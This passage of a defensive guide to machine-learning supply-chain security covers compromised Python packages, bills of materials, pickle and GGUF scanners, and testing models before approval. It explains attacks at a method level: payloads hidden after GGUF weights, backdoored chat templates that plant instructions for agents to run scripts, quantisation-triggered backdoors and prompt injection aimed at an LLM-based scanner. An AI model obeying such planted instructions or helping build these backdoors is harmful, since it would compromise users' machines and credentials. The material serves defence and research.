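PyPI compared those downloads with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute and estimated that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Many teams may never have chosen LiteLLM, since agent frameworks and MCP connectors can install it as a dependency. According to Willison, Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the versions containing the malware.

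An earlier attack hit Ultralytics, a package for image-recognition models, in December 2024. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attackers first planted code in a cache that the project's build system used, so the genuine build process published their malware. They then published more malware with an old key that nobody had revoked. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, report that the malicious versions were available for over 12 hours.

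Attestations would have exposed only the second round of releases, which had no matching records. The first round had them because it came from the project's real build process.

| Package | When | Time available | What the malware did | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics | 4–7 December 2024 | Over 12 hours | Mined cryptocurrency | A lock file made earlier, or a three-day delay; for the second round, a check for missing attestations |
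| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Stole passwords and keys | A lock file made earlier, or a three-day delay |
| Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services | Reported by PyPI on 2 April 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Stole passwords and keys | A lock file made earlier, or a three-day delay |

Only the maintainers could have prevented these attacks at the source. Filippo Valsorda surveyed 18 compromises from 2024 and 2025 and traced most to phishing, stolen long-lived credentials and unsafe build processes. Teams that use the packages can control only when and how they install them.

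Developers can also look for warning signs when they update a lock file. Willison points out that the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on PyPI without a matching release on GitHub, where the project publishes its code. The same was true of a March attack on Axios, a JavaScript package with 101 million weekly downloads. The malicious Axios versions also added a new dependency, which a reviewer could have seen in the changes to the lock file.

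### Container images and build credentials

LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by the attack because its builders had pinned the versions of the packages inside it. A team that uses someone else's image relies on the image's builders to take similar care, so it should find out how they choose package versions.

Container image names usually end in a tag such as "latest" or "v1.83.0", which the publisher can move to a different image. The developer should pin the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, and verify the signature if there is one. LiteLLM has signed its images since version 1.83.0. It recommends fetching the public key from a fixed commit, because the safety of a release tag depends on the rules that stop people from moving it.

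A scanner then lists the software in the image and checks it against databases of known vulnerabilities. It would probably have missed LiteLLM's malware in the first hour, before anyone had reported it, so the team needs to scan images again after release. The results go to the security engineer with the digest of the scanned image.

Security scanners can themselves be compromised. LiteLLM believes the attack on it began with Trivy, a scanner that its build system ran. Attackers had compromised Trivy and used it to steal credentials, which probably included the key for publishing on PyPI. A scanning job needs to read files, but it doesn't need a key that can publish or deploy software. The team should pin the scanner's version, give each job only the credentials it needs, and prefer credentials that expire within minutes. It should also revoke old keys as soon as a replacement works, because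 the Ultralytics attackers used a key that may have been left over from an earlier publishing system.

Passwords can also end up in the finished image. Images consist of layers, so if a developer copies a password file into one layer and deletes it in the next, anyone with the image can still recover it from the earlier layer. Docker and similar tools can make a password available to a single build step without saving it in the image. If a password is already in an image that other people can download, the team has to replace the password, because rebuilding the image doesn't remove it from copies already downloaded.

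Notebooks and tool connectors should be subject to the same rules as other software. Some setup guides give a start command that fetches the connector's newest version each time, so the team's lock files no longer control which version runs.

### What an SBOM and an AIBOM record

The lock file covers one language's packages, while a software bill of materials (SBOM) covers the whole product, including the operating system inside the container. The SBOM uses a format that other organisations' tools can read.

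The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA and 17 partner agencies published on 29 July 2026 to replace a US list from 2021. An SBOM should give each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, hash, licence and relationship to other components. It should also record who made the SBOM, with which tool, and at what stage of the build. It should include indirect dependencies at every level. If a field is empty, the SBOM's author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. A buyer can then ask the supplier about withheld information and see where the supplier has not traced its own product.

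CISA names two widely used inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both of which are international standards. It advises organisations to accept any widely used, interoperable format. CycloneDX has been able to describe machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023, and its standard dates from December 2025. SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024, but the ISO standard that CISA cites is from 2021 and lacks them. A team that asks for an SPDX file covering a model should therefore specify version 3.0 or later.

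An AIBOM supplements an ordinary SBOM with information about the model and its data. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of AIBOM contents in May 2026. The list has seven groups of fields, which cover the AIBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to require both an SBOM and an AIBOM.

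Governments are still cautious about requiring their own suppliers to provide such lists. TechInformed reports that a January 2026 memorandum from the US budget office lets federal agencies request SBOMs in contracts but does not oblige them to.

A short entry for one of Alibaba's models, using the G7 group's model fields and one dataset field, could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where the team got it |
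|---|---|---|
| Name and producer | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by Alibaba's Qwen team | Product manager's publisher check |
| Identifier and version | `pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct`, with the full commit identifier | Developer's download record |
| Date | September 2024 | Publisher's announcement |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B | Publisher's description |
| Hash | SHA-256 of each weight file | Developer's own calculation |
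| Properties | About 7.6 billion parameters, transformer | Configuration file |
| Input and output | Text in, text out | Publisher's description and the team's tests |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Saved licence text |
| Training datasets | Unknown | Publisher does not release them |
| Dependencies | Transformers and its packages | Lock file, with a link to the SBOM |

The third column is not part of the G7 group's list, but it is useful to keep because it distinguishes what the developer calculated, such as the hash, from what the publisher claimed, such as the lineage.

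### What an inventory cannot show

A bill of materials helps most when someone announces a compromise. On 24 March, a team with current bills of materials could have searched them for the two compromised versions of LiteLLM within minutes. Teams without them had to search their build records, and LiteLLM published scripts to help. Even a good bill of materials covers only released products, so it would not have included a copy that a developer installed on a laptop for an hour.

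Before the announcement, the same list would have shown LiteLLM 1.82.8 as an ordinary component with a correct hash. An SBOM or AIBOM does not reveal malware or backdoors. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says its list is not enough by itself and teams need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

Missing components are harder to notice. CISA wants buyers to be able to rule out a new vulnerability if the affected component is not on the list. That works only when the list is complete, and the guidance includes no test for missing components, according to TechInformed. A developer can catch some omissions by comparing the list with what a scanner finds in the released image, though the list and the scanner may both miss code that someone copied into the project by hand.

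Hosted software can change many times a day, and CISA warns that a new inventory for each change could overwhelm both supplier and customer.

An AIBOM also omits what the model is allowed to do. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a separate field for a system's autonomy but decided against it. The retailer's tools for drafting emails and issuing refunds could therefore have almost identical AIBOMs, even though they belong in different risk tiers.

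### The dependency checklist

The developer completes these items before the first release and repeats them whenever the lock file or image changes.

| Item | Required evidence | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the intended package? | The project's own documentation naming it, with the maintainers and first release date from the registry | The name comes only from a coding model or someone else's instructions |
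| Does the lock file cover everything? | A lock file with an exact version and hash for every package, including indirect ones | Any package lacks a version or hash |
| Why did the lock file change? | A reviewed comparison with the previous version, and a reason for each new package | Nobody can explain a new package |
| Where do packages come from? | The mirror's address, and a test in which an unapproved package fails to install | The build machine can reach a public registry |
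| Are new releases old enough? | The delay setting, and the release date of each newly locked version | A release is younger than the delay and the developer has not named the security fix it contains |
| Is this the approved image? | Image digest, signature result if the publisher signs, and a dated scan report | The settings use a tag, or a serious finding has no written decision |
| Are notebooks and connectors under control? | A list of connectors with their versions and access, and the source of any notebook in use | A connector fetches its newest version when it starts |
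| Which credentials can the build use? | A list for each job, and a search of every image layer for passwords | A scanning job can publish or deploy, or the image contains a password |
| Is the inventory complete? | An SBOM and, for downloaded models, an AIBOM, with unknown fields marked and a comparison with the released image | The image contains a component that is not on the list |

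## Security team checks by scanning and isolation

The developer gives the security engineer a quarantined copy of the model that nobody has loaded yet, with a list of its files and their hashes. The engineer first scans the files, inspecting them without running any code they contain, and then runs the model in a sandbox where a malicious file could do little harm.

A separate security team scans and isolates the model because the developer wants it to pass. Developers can usually think of an innocent explanation for a warning about a familiar library, and they are usually right, which makes it easy to excuse the rare malicious file too. Security staff can also keep scanners and a sandbox up to date for every project.

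### What a scanner looks for

Signature matching, the oldest method, compares files with fragments of known malware. ClamAV, a free antivirus program that Hugging Face runs on every uploaded file, works this way. It finds only malware that someone has already catalogued, and an attacker can often hide malware from it by compressing the malicious file.

Other scanners read the instructions in a pickle file. These instructions can fetch a function by name, such as `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands, and then call it. A scanner can list the function names without calling the functions and compare them with a denylist of dangerous ones. ModelScan, from the security firm Protect AI, works this way. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines a denylist with a list of trusted names.

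No denylist is complete. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) tested ModelScan on 84 malicious pickle models, and it missed nine. Five used functions not on its denylist. Three used an ordinary function such as `numpy.load` to load a second, harmful file. The last contained an early stop instruction, and ModelScan stopped reading there.

Harmless files also use some of the listed functions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of their pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Manual inspection of the 21 found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used `getattr`, a built-in Python function that fetches part of an object and that attackers also use. ModelScan, PickleScan and a third scanner, Fickling, flagged all 21. Agreement among scanners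 is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious when they all judge it by the names in it.

Pickle is less common in new models than in old ones. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, while Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of the newer ones. The 9.3% figure excludes older models, which many teams still use.

### Allowlists built from a library's code

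An allowlist permits only the functions that a legitimate model needs. PyTorch's weights-only mode uses the same list for every model, and that list leaves out functions that some models need. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model this mode would block. The developers of flair, a text analysis library, switched the mode off so that their models would load.

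PickleBall makes a separate list for each library by analysing its source code. It starts from the type of model the library should return. If that type has its own method for rebuilding itself, PickleBall permits the function the method names. Otherwise, it permits the type and moves on to its subtypes and the types of its parts, until it finds nothing new.

PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader and blocks any call outside the list. If the file only imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops only if the program later uses it. Many harmless models contain leftover training settings that nobody uses, and this substitution lets them load.

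In a test on models from 16 libraries, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones. Weights-only mode also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to build a list and slowed loading by about 2%.

The results varied widely by library. PickleBall loaded all 76 models made with sentence_transformers but only 15 of 51 made with YOLOv11, partly because YOLO's files use inconsistent names for the same functions. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis would work. Most of the models imported three to five items, but their lists permitted more than 760. An attacker might chain permitted functions into something harmful, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

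PickleBall's refusal to load a file is therefore poor evidence that the file is malicious. A successful load is better evidence that the file is safe than a clean denylist scan, because the file ran without calling anything outside PickleBall's list of allowed calls.

### Following a pickle's instructions without obeying them

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, examines how a file uses each function. It lets PyTorch or another trusted library unpack the file, because scanners that unpack files in their own way can miss content that the library would load. DITTO then follows the pickle's instructions but records each risky call instead of making it. It discards the routine steps and sends the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as likely benign or likely malicious. For one malicious file, discarding the routine steps reduced 258 steps to two,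 which showed the file running the attacker's text as code.

This approach also catches an attack that Qin and colleagues discovered. Python keeps a table of numbered shortcuts to functions, and a pickle can change the table so that a harmless-looking number points to `os.system`. ModelScan missed both of their examples of this attack.

In a test on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO caught every malicious model and raised an average of seven false alarms per run. It took about four seconds per model, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the older scanners. Its accuracy depends on the language model it uses. It missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that printed a message, when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default model, but made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

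In seven of the 20 false alarms the researchers reviewed, the tool's reasoning described the file as harmless. An attacker can also put instructions in the pickle for the language model to ignore the danger. This attack failed against DITTO in a preliminary test, but that is too little evidence to rely on. Engineers who use a tool like this should read the recorded steps as well as the verdict.

### Watching what the model does to the machine

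An attacker can hide code in a file in many ways, but the code eventually has to act on the machine, for example by starting a program or opening a connection. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents MOAT, a design that watches for these actions by recording system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system for files, connections and new processes.

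The researchers ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and listed the 4 to 21 actions that each library needs when it loads or uses a model. Their tool, RE-MOAT, starts recording after the library has finished starting, then flags any action that is not on the list. Keras models load in almost the same way as each other, so this should produce fewer false alarms than it would for ordinary software, where a text editor and a web browser need very different access.

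RE-MOAT detected all 31 test exploits, including four that used a previously undisclosed Keras weakness. It also loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which the researchers confirmed were malicious. They did not inspect the rest, so nobody knows how many malicious files the tool missed. They also left out 10,815 files because they needed extra packages.

RE-MOAT's results on the PickleBall models depend on what counts as malicious. Of 80 files that earlier researchers had called malicious, 21 did not harm the machine, and most of those only printed a message. RE-MOAT flagged none of the 21. Digregorio and colleagues count them as harmless, which gives the tool a perfect score. A security team should still want to know about them, because a model that runs someone's test code should not be used in a product.

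Malware can also evade monitoring by detecting it or by waiting until it stops. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though the researchers knew of no model file that does it. They excluded three more malicious files because these worked only on Windows and the tests ran on Linux. A team whose developers load models on Windows also needs a Windows sandbox.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused | Tested by |
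|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 | Kellas and colleagues |
| Weights-only mode | One fixed allowlist | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 | Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 | Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleScan | Denylist and trusted names | 0% of those it could scan | 28.7% of those it could scan | Qin and colleagues |
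| DITTO | Recorded steps and a language model | 0 of 92 | About 7 of 959 | Qin and colleagues |
| RE-MOAT | System calls | 0 of 59, or 21 of 80 with the earlier labels | 0 of 275, or 0 of 254 with the earlier labels | Digregorio and colleagues |

Each group tested its own tool, and the test sets differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Results can depend heavily on the set-up. Fickling, for example, wrongly flagged 42.5% of harmless models in the RE-MOAT comparison and 99.5% in the DITTO one.

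### Flaws in loaders that promise safety

The security team still needs to run these checks even when a loader has a safe setting. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio and colleagues examined two loaders advertised as restoring a complete model safely: Keras with its safe mode on, and Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced for sharing scikit-learn models. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format, instead of pickle. The researchers found six new flaws, each of which let a model file run code of the attacker's choice.

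| Loader | How the attack worked | Fixed by version |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The file named a Python function that starts programs, and Keras treated it as a layer of the model | 3.9 |
| Keras | The file used Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off and then load a second model | 3.11.3 |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on older .h5 files, and Keras gave no warning | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | The file started from a harmless object and worked its way to Python's internal functions | 0.12.0 |
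| Skops | The user approved one function name, but the loader ran a different function | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | A tool for writing model descriptions switched to a pickle-based loader without telling the user | 0.13.0 |

JSON contains no code, but both loaders turn it into Python objects and function calls, so their safety depends on how strictly they check those objects and calls. The second Keras attack bypassed the fix for the first. When the researchers reported the third, Google's security team replied that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary, though the Keras developers fixed the flaw. Updating the loader fixes these six flaws, but the security engineer should assume that others remain.

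### When "Safe" means that nobody could read the file

Digregorio and colleagues then tested whether Hugging Face's scanners would catch their exploits. With the company's permission, they uploaded the six exploits and five comparison files. Several of the comparison files contained a Lambda layer, a part of a Keras model that can hold Python code. The flaws had been public for several weeks, and the researchers did not disguise any of the files.

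| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Keras exploit | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Second Keras exploit | Suspicious | Still in the queue | None |
| Third Keras exploit (a malicious Lambda layer in .h5) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| First and second Skops exploits | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Third Skops exploit (a pickle) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
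| Malicious Lambda layer in .keras | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, in both Keras formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | **Unsafe** |
| No Lambda layer, in both Keras formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Two working Skops exploits were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the Skops format. Protect AI reported "No issue" for files it had no rules to check. PickleScan classified the third exploit as "not a pickle" because of its .skops extension, but recognised the same file with a .pkl extension.

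The files whose Lambda layers did nothing received the same label as real attacks. Protect AI's rule flagged files for containing a Lambda layer, but it missed the malicious layer in the .keras file. Protect AI did catch the first Keras exploit, using a rule it had added after the flaw became public.

Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate. The same files might also receive different labels today, because Hugging Face announced another scanner, VirusTotal, in October 2025. The test still shows that the final label does not distinguish a file that passed from one that no scanner could read, so the engineer should save each scanner's result.

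Labels like these affect how careful people are. The same researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running short pieces of loading code. For Keras, average comfort rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch, turning on weights-only mode raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. Thirty-nine of the 53 said that hubs that scan their models would make them more comfortable.

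The researchers suggest that the word "safe" explains part of the difference between Keras and PyTorch, but the survey cannot separate the name's effect from other causes. Safe mode does block some attacks, so some extra comfort was reasonable. The PyTorch question also mentioned that users would need to supply the model's code separately, which may have worried people. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and professional contacts, so the averages may not hold for developers in general. The survey is still a good reason to have someone other than the developer decide what a label means.

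### What a GGUF file can hide

Pickle scanners are of no use for GGUF files. Düzgün scanned Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models, all in this format. They came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

The start of a GGUF file lists where each table of weights begins and ends. Programs that run the model read only those parts, so an attacker can add anything after the last table without affecting the model. Mir2k hid its remote-control program for Windows there. In the first file, half a megabyte of filler after the program hid it from scanners that check only the last few kilobytes. In the second, Mir2k compressed the program so antivirus signatures no longer matched.

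Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). On 26 November the account changed both chat templates so that every answer began with the command that unpacks the program. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) points out that anyone who downloaded a model before that date has the program but not the altered template. A scan that checked only the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong.

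When a user typed "What is", the templates in the three timdedid models inserted a false system instruction that any AI agent with command-line access should download and run a script. The models contained no hidden program.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but an identical copy of one file was still available that day on Ollama, another site for downloading models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed the match by comparing hashes. Security staff can look for copies inside their own organisation the same way, because a file's hash stays the same when someone renames or copies it.

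A simple script can check for hidden data by reading the list at the start of the file, working out where the last table ends, and comparing that with the file's size. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does this without running the model, and can write a clean copy with the same weights. A clean copy is useful for studying an attack, but a team that finds hidden malware should reject everything from that publisher.

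### Comparing the chat template with the original

Chat templates need their own check because scanners generally treat them as harmless settings. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with backdoored templates to Hugging Face, and the site's scans raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when their paper was published.

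Filters in the finished application are unlikely to help, because they usually examine what users type or what an agent reads, while the template adds its instruction to the trusted system text. In one set of agent tests, the backdoor made Mistral-8B use the attacker's tool in 83% of runs that contained the trigger. The most effective defence reduced this to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

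A template is readable text, so the security engineer can extract it from the file and compare it line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. A backdoor then appears as extra lines. Fogel and colleagues describe a suspicious pattern in which the template checks the user's messages for a particular phrase and adds a system instruction if it finds it. Encoded text, web addresses and operating-system commands are also warning signs.

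Many differences are harmless, because people often change templates to adjust formatting or add safety rules. Someone therefore has to read each difference, and an attacker who expects this can disguise the trigger. A team could reduce the work by keeping hashes of the templates it has already read and reviewing only new ones, since about 180,000 GGUF repositories contained only 3,130 distinct templates (Fogel et al.). If there is no original to compare against, the engineer can replace the template with one the team has written.

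### Why most alarms on a large hub are false

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Faisal reports that Hugging Face held 226,310 GGUF repositories on the day of Düzgün's scan, and five contained malicious models. Suppose a scanner catches 99% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- It flags 99% of the 5 malicious models, which is about 5.
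- It flags 1% of the 226,305 harmless models, which is about 2,263.
- Of roughly 2,268 alarms, 5 are real, or about one in 450.

An engineer who knew only that the scanner was "99% accurate" might expect nearly every alarm to be real.

An organisation's own rate of malicious files will differ from the hub's. It will be lower for teams that use well-known publishers and check the accounts first, and higher for those that download "uncensored" models from strangers, since both Mir2k models were of this kind. An attacker may also aim a model at one company or industry. The rate also varies by file type. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files, about one in 3,400, compared with one in 45,000 for the GGUF repositories. Both rates are minimums because they count only what the tools detected.

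The number of files matters more for planning. A company that scans 200 files a year would get about two false alarms with the imaginary scanner and about 57 at PickleScan's rate in the DITTO test. If its files resembled the PyTorch and Keras sample, it would have about a 6% chance each year of receiving at least one malicious file. An engineer can investigate two alarms properly but would probably start dismissing them if there were 57, so a security team should measure a scanner's false alarms on models it already trusts before making the scanner compulsory.

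### Working through an alarm

Nobody loads a flagged file until the security engineer has closed the alarm. The quickest checks come first:

1. The engineer confirms that the application needs the file. If the repository also offers the weights as safetensors, the developer can delete the flagged pickle, and the investigation can end there unless the contents look deliberately malicious.
2. The engineer reads the rule behind the alarm. "Contains a Lambda layer" describes a feature that honest models also have, whereas "starts a shell" describes an action that no model needs.
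3. A tool such as Python's `pickletools` prints a pickle's instructions without carrying them out. The engineer looks at what the file passes to the flagged function. Using `getattr` to fetch a layer's own method is normal, while using `eval` on a long piece of text is not.
4. If the function is unfamiliar, the engineer looks for it in the source code of the library that made the model. An honest model seldom calls anything that its library does not use.
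5. If the purpose is still unclear, the engineer runs the file in the sandbox or rejects the model. The team sets a deadline in advance, because an alarm with no deadline tends to end with someone approving the model under pressure.

The engineer records the decision against the file's hash, so that the team investigates the file again only if it changes. If the file is malicious, the engineer searches the organisation's machines for the hash, reports the repository to the hub and tells the product manager to drop the publisher. Anyone who has already loaded the file should assume that an attacker has every password on the machine they used.

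### The isolated first run

The security engineer creates a temporary virtual machine for the model's first run, using a clean image and the same library versions as production. A virtual machine separates the model from other systems better than a container, which shares the host operating system's kernel.

The machine has no connection to the internet or to internal systems. The developer copies in the model and the approved packages beforehand. The engineer logs every attempted connection, including web address lookups, because loading a model from a local folder needs no network connection. If the library tries to fetch a missing file from the hub, the engineer adds that file and starts again with the network still off.

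The machine also holds no real credentials. The engineer checks it for passwords in environment variables, cloud keys, hub tokens and the token that some container systems supply automatically. A fake login key in the usual folder can help detect theft. One of the TensorFlow exploits in the RE-MOAT tests reads a private login key and sends it off the machine, and a log would record the file's attempt to read the fake one.

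All test data is public or invented. The online retailer's testers would write their own emails about returns, since a real customer email could leak if the isolation failed. The model folder is read-only, so code in one file cannot alter another file.

The engineer starts recording just before loading the model with the settings planned for production. Some attacks run only when the model responds, so the engineer also sends it a range of ordinary requests. While investigating an alarm, the engineer can repeat the run with the loader's restrictions off to see what a blocked file would have done. Digregorio and colleagues turned off these restrictions in their tests for a similar reason.

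The logs list each program started, each file read or written, and each connection attempted. They go to a separate system, where code in the sandbox cannot erase them. General monitoring tools such as Falco and Sysmon can record most of these events, but they do not separate the library's start-up from the model's own behaviour. The engineer can get a baseline by first running a trusted model with the same library.

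Afterwards the engineer deletes the virtual machine and its disk rather than reusing them for another model. If the logs contain something unexplained, the engineer first saves a copy of the machine for investigation. Only the logs, the test results and any converted model file that the team has approved leave the sandbox.

A model can be dangerous even if its first run shows no suspicious activity. The Mir2k models would have printed a command, which appears in the logs only as text and does nothing until a user runs it. A backdoor in the weights also needs no unusual access to the machine, so finding one requires testing the model's behaviour.

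### The security checklist for files

The security engineer completes these items for each downloaded model, and again for each new commit.

| Item | Required evidence | Stop condition | What "no issue" may be taken to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a scanner read every file? | Scanner names, versions and date, with a result for each file's hash | A file has no result, an unsupported format or an unfinished scan | These scanners found nothing they recognised on that date |
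| What did the hub's scanners report? | Each scanner's own result, saved with the commit identifier | A warning has no written explanation | No scanner on the hub raised a warning, though some may not support the format |
| What would a pickle call? | A list of its imports and calls, and the allowlist used | The file calls something that nobody can explain | The file calls only permitted functions, which an attacker might still combine |
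| Does a GGUF file contain extra data? | The file's size and the end of its last table of weights | Unexplained data follows the weights | Nobody has added data at the end, but the template and weights still need checks |
| Has anyone changed the chat template? | A line-by-line comparison with the original publisher's template | Nobody can explain a difference, or nobody has read a template that has no original | The template is as trustworthy as the original publisher |
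| Has someone closed every alarm? | The rule, the explanation, the engineer's name and the file's hash | An alarm is still open at the deadline | An engineer found an innocent explanation for this exact file |
| Did the isolated run stay within bounds? | Logs, loading settings, operating system and the requests sent | The model started a program, tried to connect or opened a file without a known reason | The model did nothing suspicious to that machine during that run |
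| Is the sandbox gone? | A record of its deletion, and a list of what left it | Someone has reused the machine, or an unapproved file has left it | Code from this model cannot affect the next test |

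## Testing the model's behaviour before approval

A model can pass every scan and still behave badly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's files, which scanners can look for, from tampering with the model's training. An attacker who tampers with the training changes the weights so that the model does something harmful when a certain phrase appears. The file still holds ordinary numbers in the usual places, so a file scanner can't detect the change.

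A model can also behave badly without an attacker, for example by inventing a returns policy. The team therefore has to run it on realistic inputs and read its outputs.

### Criteria, test harness and hostile tests

The product manager writes the acceptance criteria before anyone runs a test. For the online retailer's email tool, the criteria might be that fewer than 1% of drafts misstate the returns policy and that no test draft reveals another customer's details. A data scientist turns these criteria into tests.

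Developers build the test harness, a program that sends every test to the model in the same way and saves the result. For each test it should record:

- the complete text the model received, including the system instructions and anything the chat template added
- the hashes of the model's files, or the exact name of a hosted model and the date
- the version of the software running the model, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are
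- the full answer, its score, and who or what scored it

Without a record of the weights, settings and results of each test run, a team can't tell whether a later failure comes from new weights, a changed setting or chance. A second language model can score thousands of answers, but a person should check a random sample of its scores.

Security testers write the adversarial tests and withhold some of them from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the system instructions until those particular tests pass.

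The written description of the intended use determines what to test. For the retailer, the plan could look like this:

| What the team tests | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | A customer wants to return shoes after 40 days | The draft offers a refund that the policy does not allow |
| Misuse | A customer asks for help in wording a false damage claim | The draft helps |
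| Instructions hidden in input | An email contains invisible text telling the model to approve a full refund | The model follows the hidden text |
| Data leakage | A customer asks about "my other order", which belongs to someone else | Any detail from the other order appears |
| Tool use | An email mentions two order numbers | The model refunds the wrong order, or calls a tool it does not need |

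For the leakage tests, a developer can put a unique string in an invented customer's record and search every answer and tool call for it. For the tool tests, the harness replaces each real tool with a stand-in that only records the request, so testers can see every refund the model tried to issue and no money is paid out.

### Testing the compressed version

Developers often test a model at full precision and then deploy a quantised copy to save memory. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who exploits this by publishing a model that behaves well until users quantise it.

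The attack relies on rounding. Suppose compression rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, so any value between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attacker trains a malicious model and works out, for each weight, the range of values that would round to the same number. As *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) explains, the attacker then retrains the model to behave well while keeping each weight within its range. The full-precision model passes its tests, but compressing it restores the malicious behaviour.

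GGUF files use more complicated rounding, but Egashira, Staab and colleagues successfully attacked them too in *Mind the Gap* (2025). They tested three models with nine types of GGUF compression. In one attack, the rate of insecure code differed by 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and compressed versions. In another, the rate at which the model inserted the attacker's chosen content differed by 85 points.

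*Watch your steps* (2025) shows that fine-tuning by the user can also bring out a model's hidden behaviour. In one small Llama model, compressing to 4 bits had the same effect, but compressing to 8 bits did not. Passing a test at 8 bits is therefore poor evidence that a 4-bit copy would pass.

The team has to test the exact package that users will get, with its final weights, compression, adapter, system instructions and chat template, since a malicious template can change a model's behaviour too. Running the same tests at full precision is also useful. Compression normally reduces accuracy slightly, but if the compressed model does something entirely different from the full-precision one, the team should stop and investigate.

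### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the compressed model handles 1,000 test emails without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails on a proportion *p* of such emails, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

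For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 1,000 tests and no failures, the bound is about 0.3%. A single failure raises it to about 0.47%. A bound of 1% requires 300 tests without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000.

At a failure rate of 0.3%, a retailer that receives 2,000 such emails a day could still see six bad drafts a day. That may be acceptable when a person reads every draft, but not when the model issues refunds by itself.

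The 3/*n* rule depends on several conditions:

- **The tests must be independent.** A thousand rewordings of ten emails are closer to ten tests than to a thousand.
- **The test emails must resemble the real ones.** A random sample of last year's emails, with personal details replaced, is better than a set that the project team made up. If every test is in English, the bound does not cover emails in Polish.
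- **The scoring must catch failures.** If the scorer misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

The rule does not apply to hostile tests, because testers choose them to cause failures rather than at random. The security tester instead reports the kinds of attack they tried, how long they spent and which attacks worked.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The 3/*n* bound can be correct even if the model has a backdoor. The model may fail on fewer than 0.3% of ordinary emails, but an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every email they send.

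Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by guessing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) points out that a model's vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens and that a trigger can be several tokens long. There are about 2.5 billion possible two-token phrases, and 1,000 tests with 100 different random phrases in each would cover about one in 25,000 of them.

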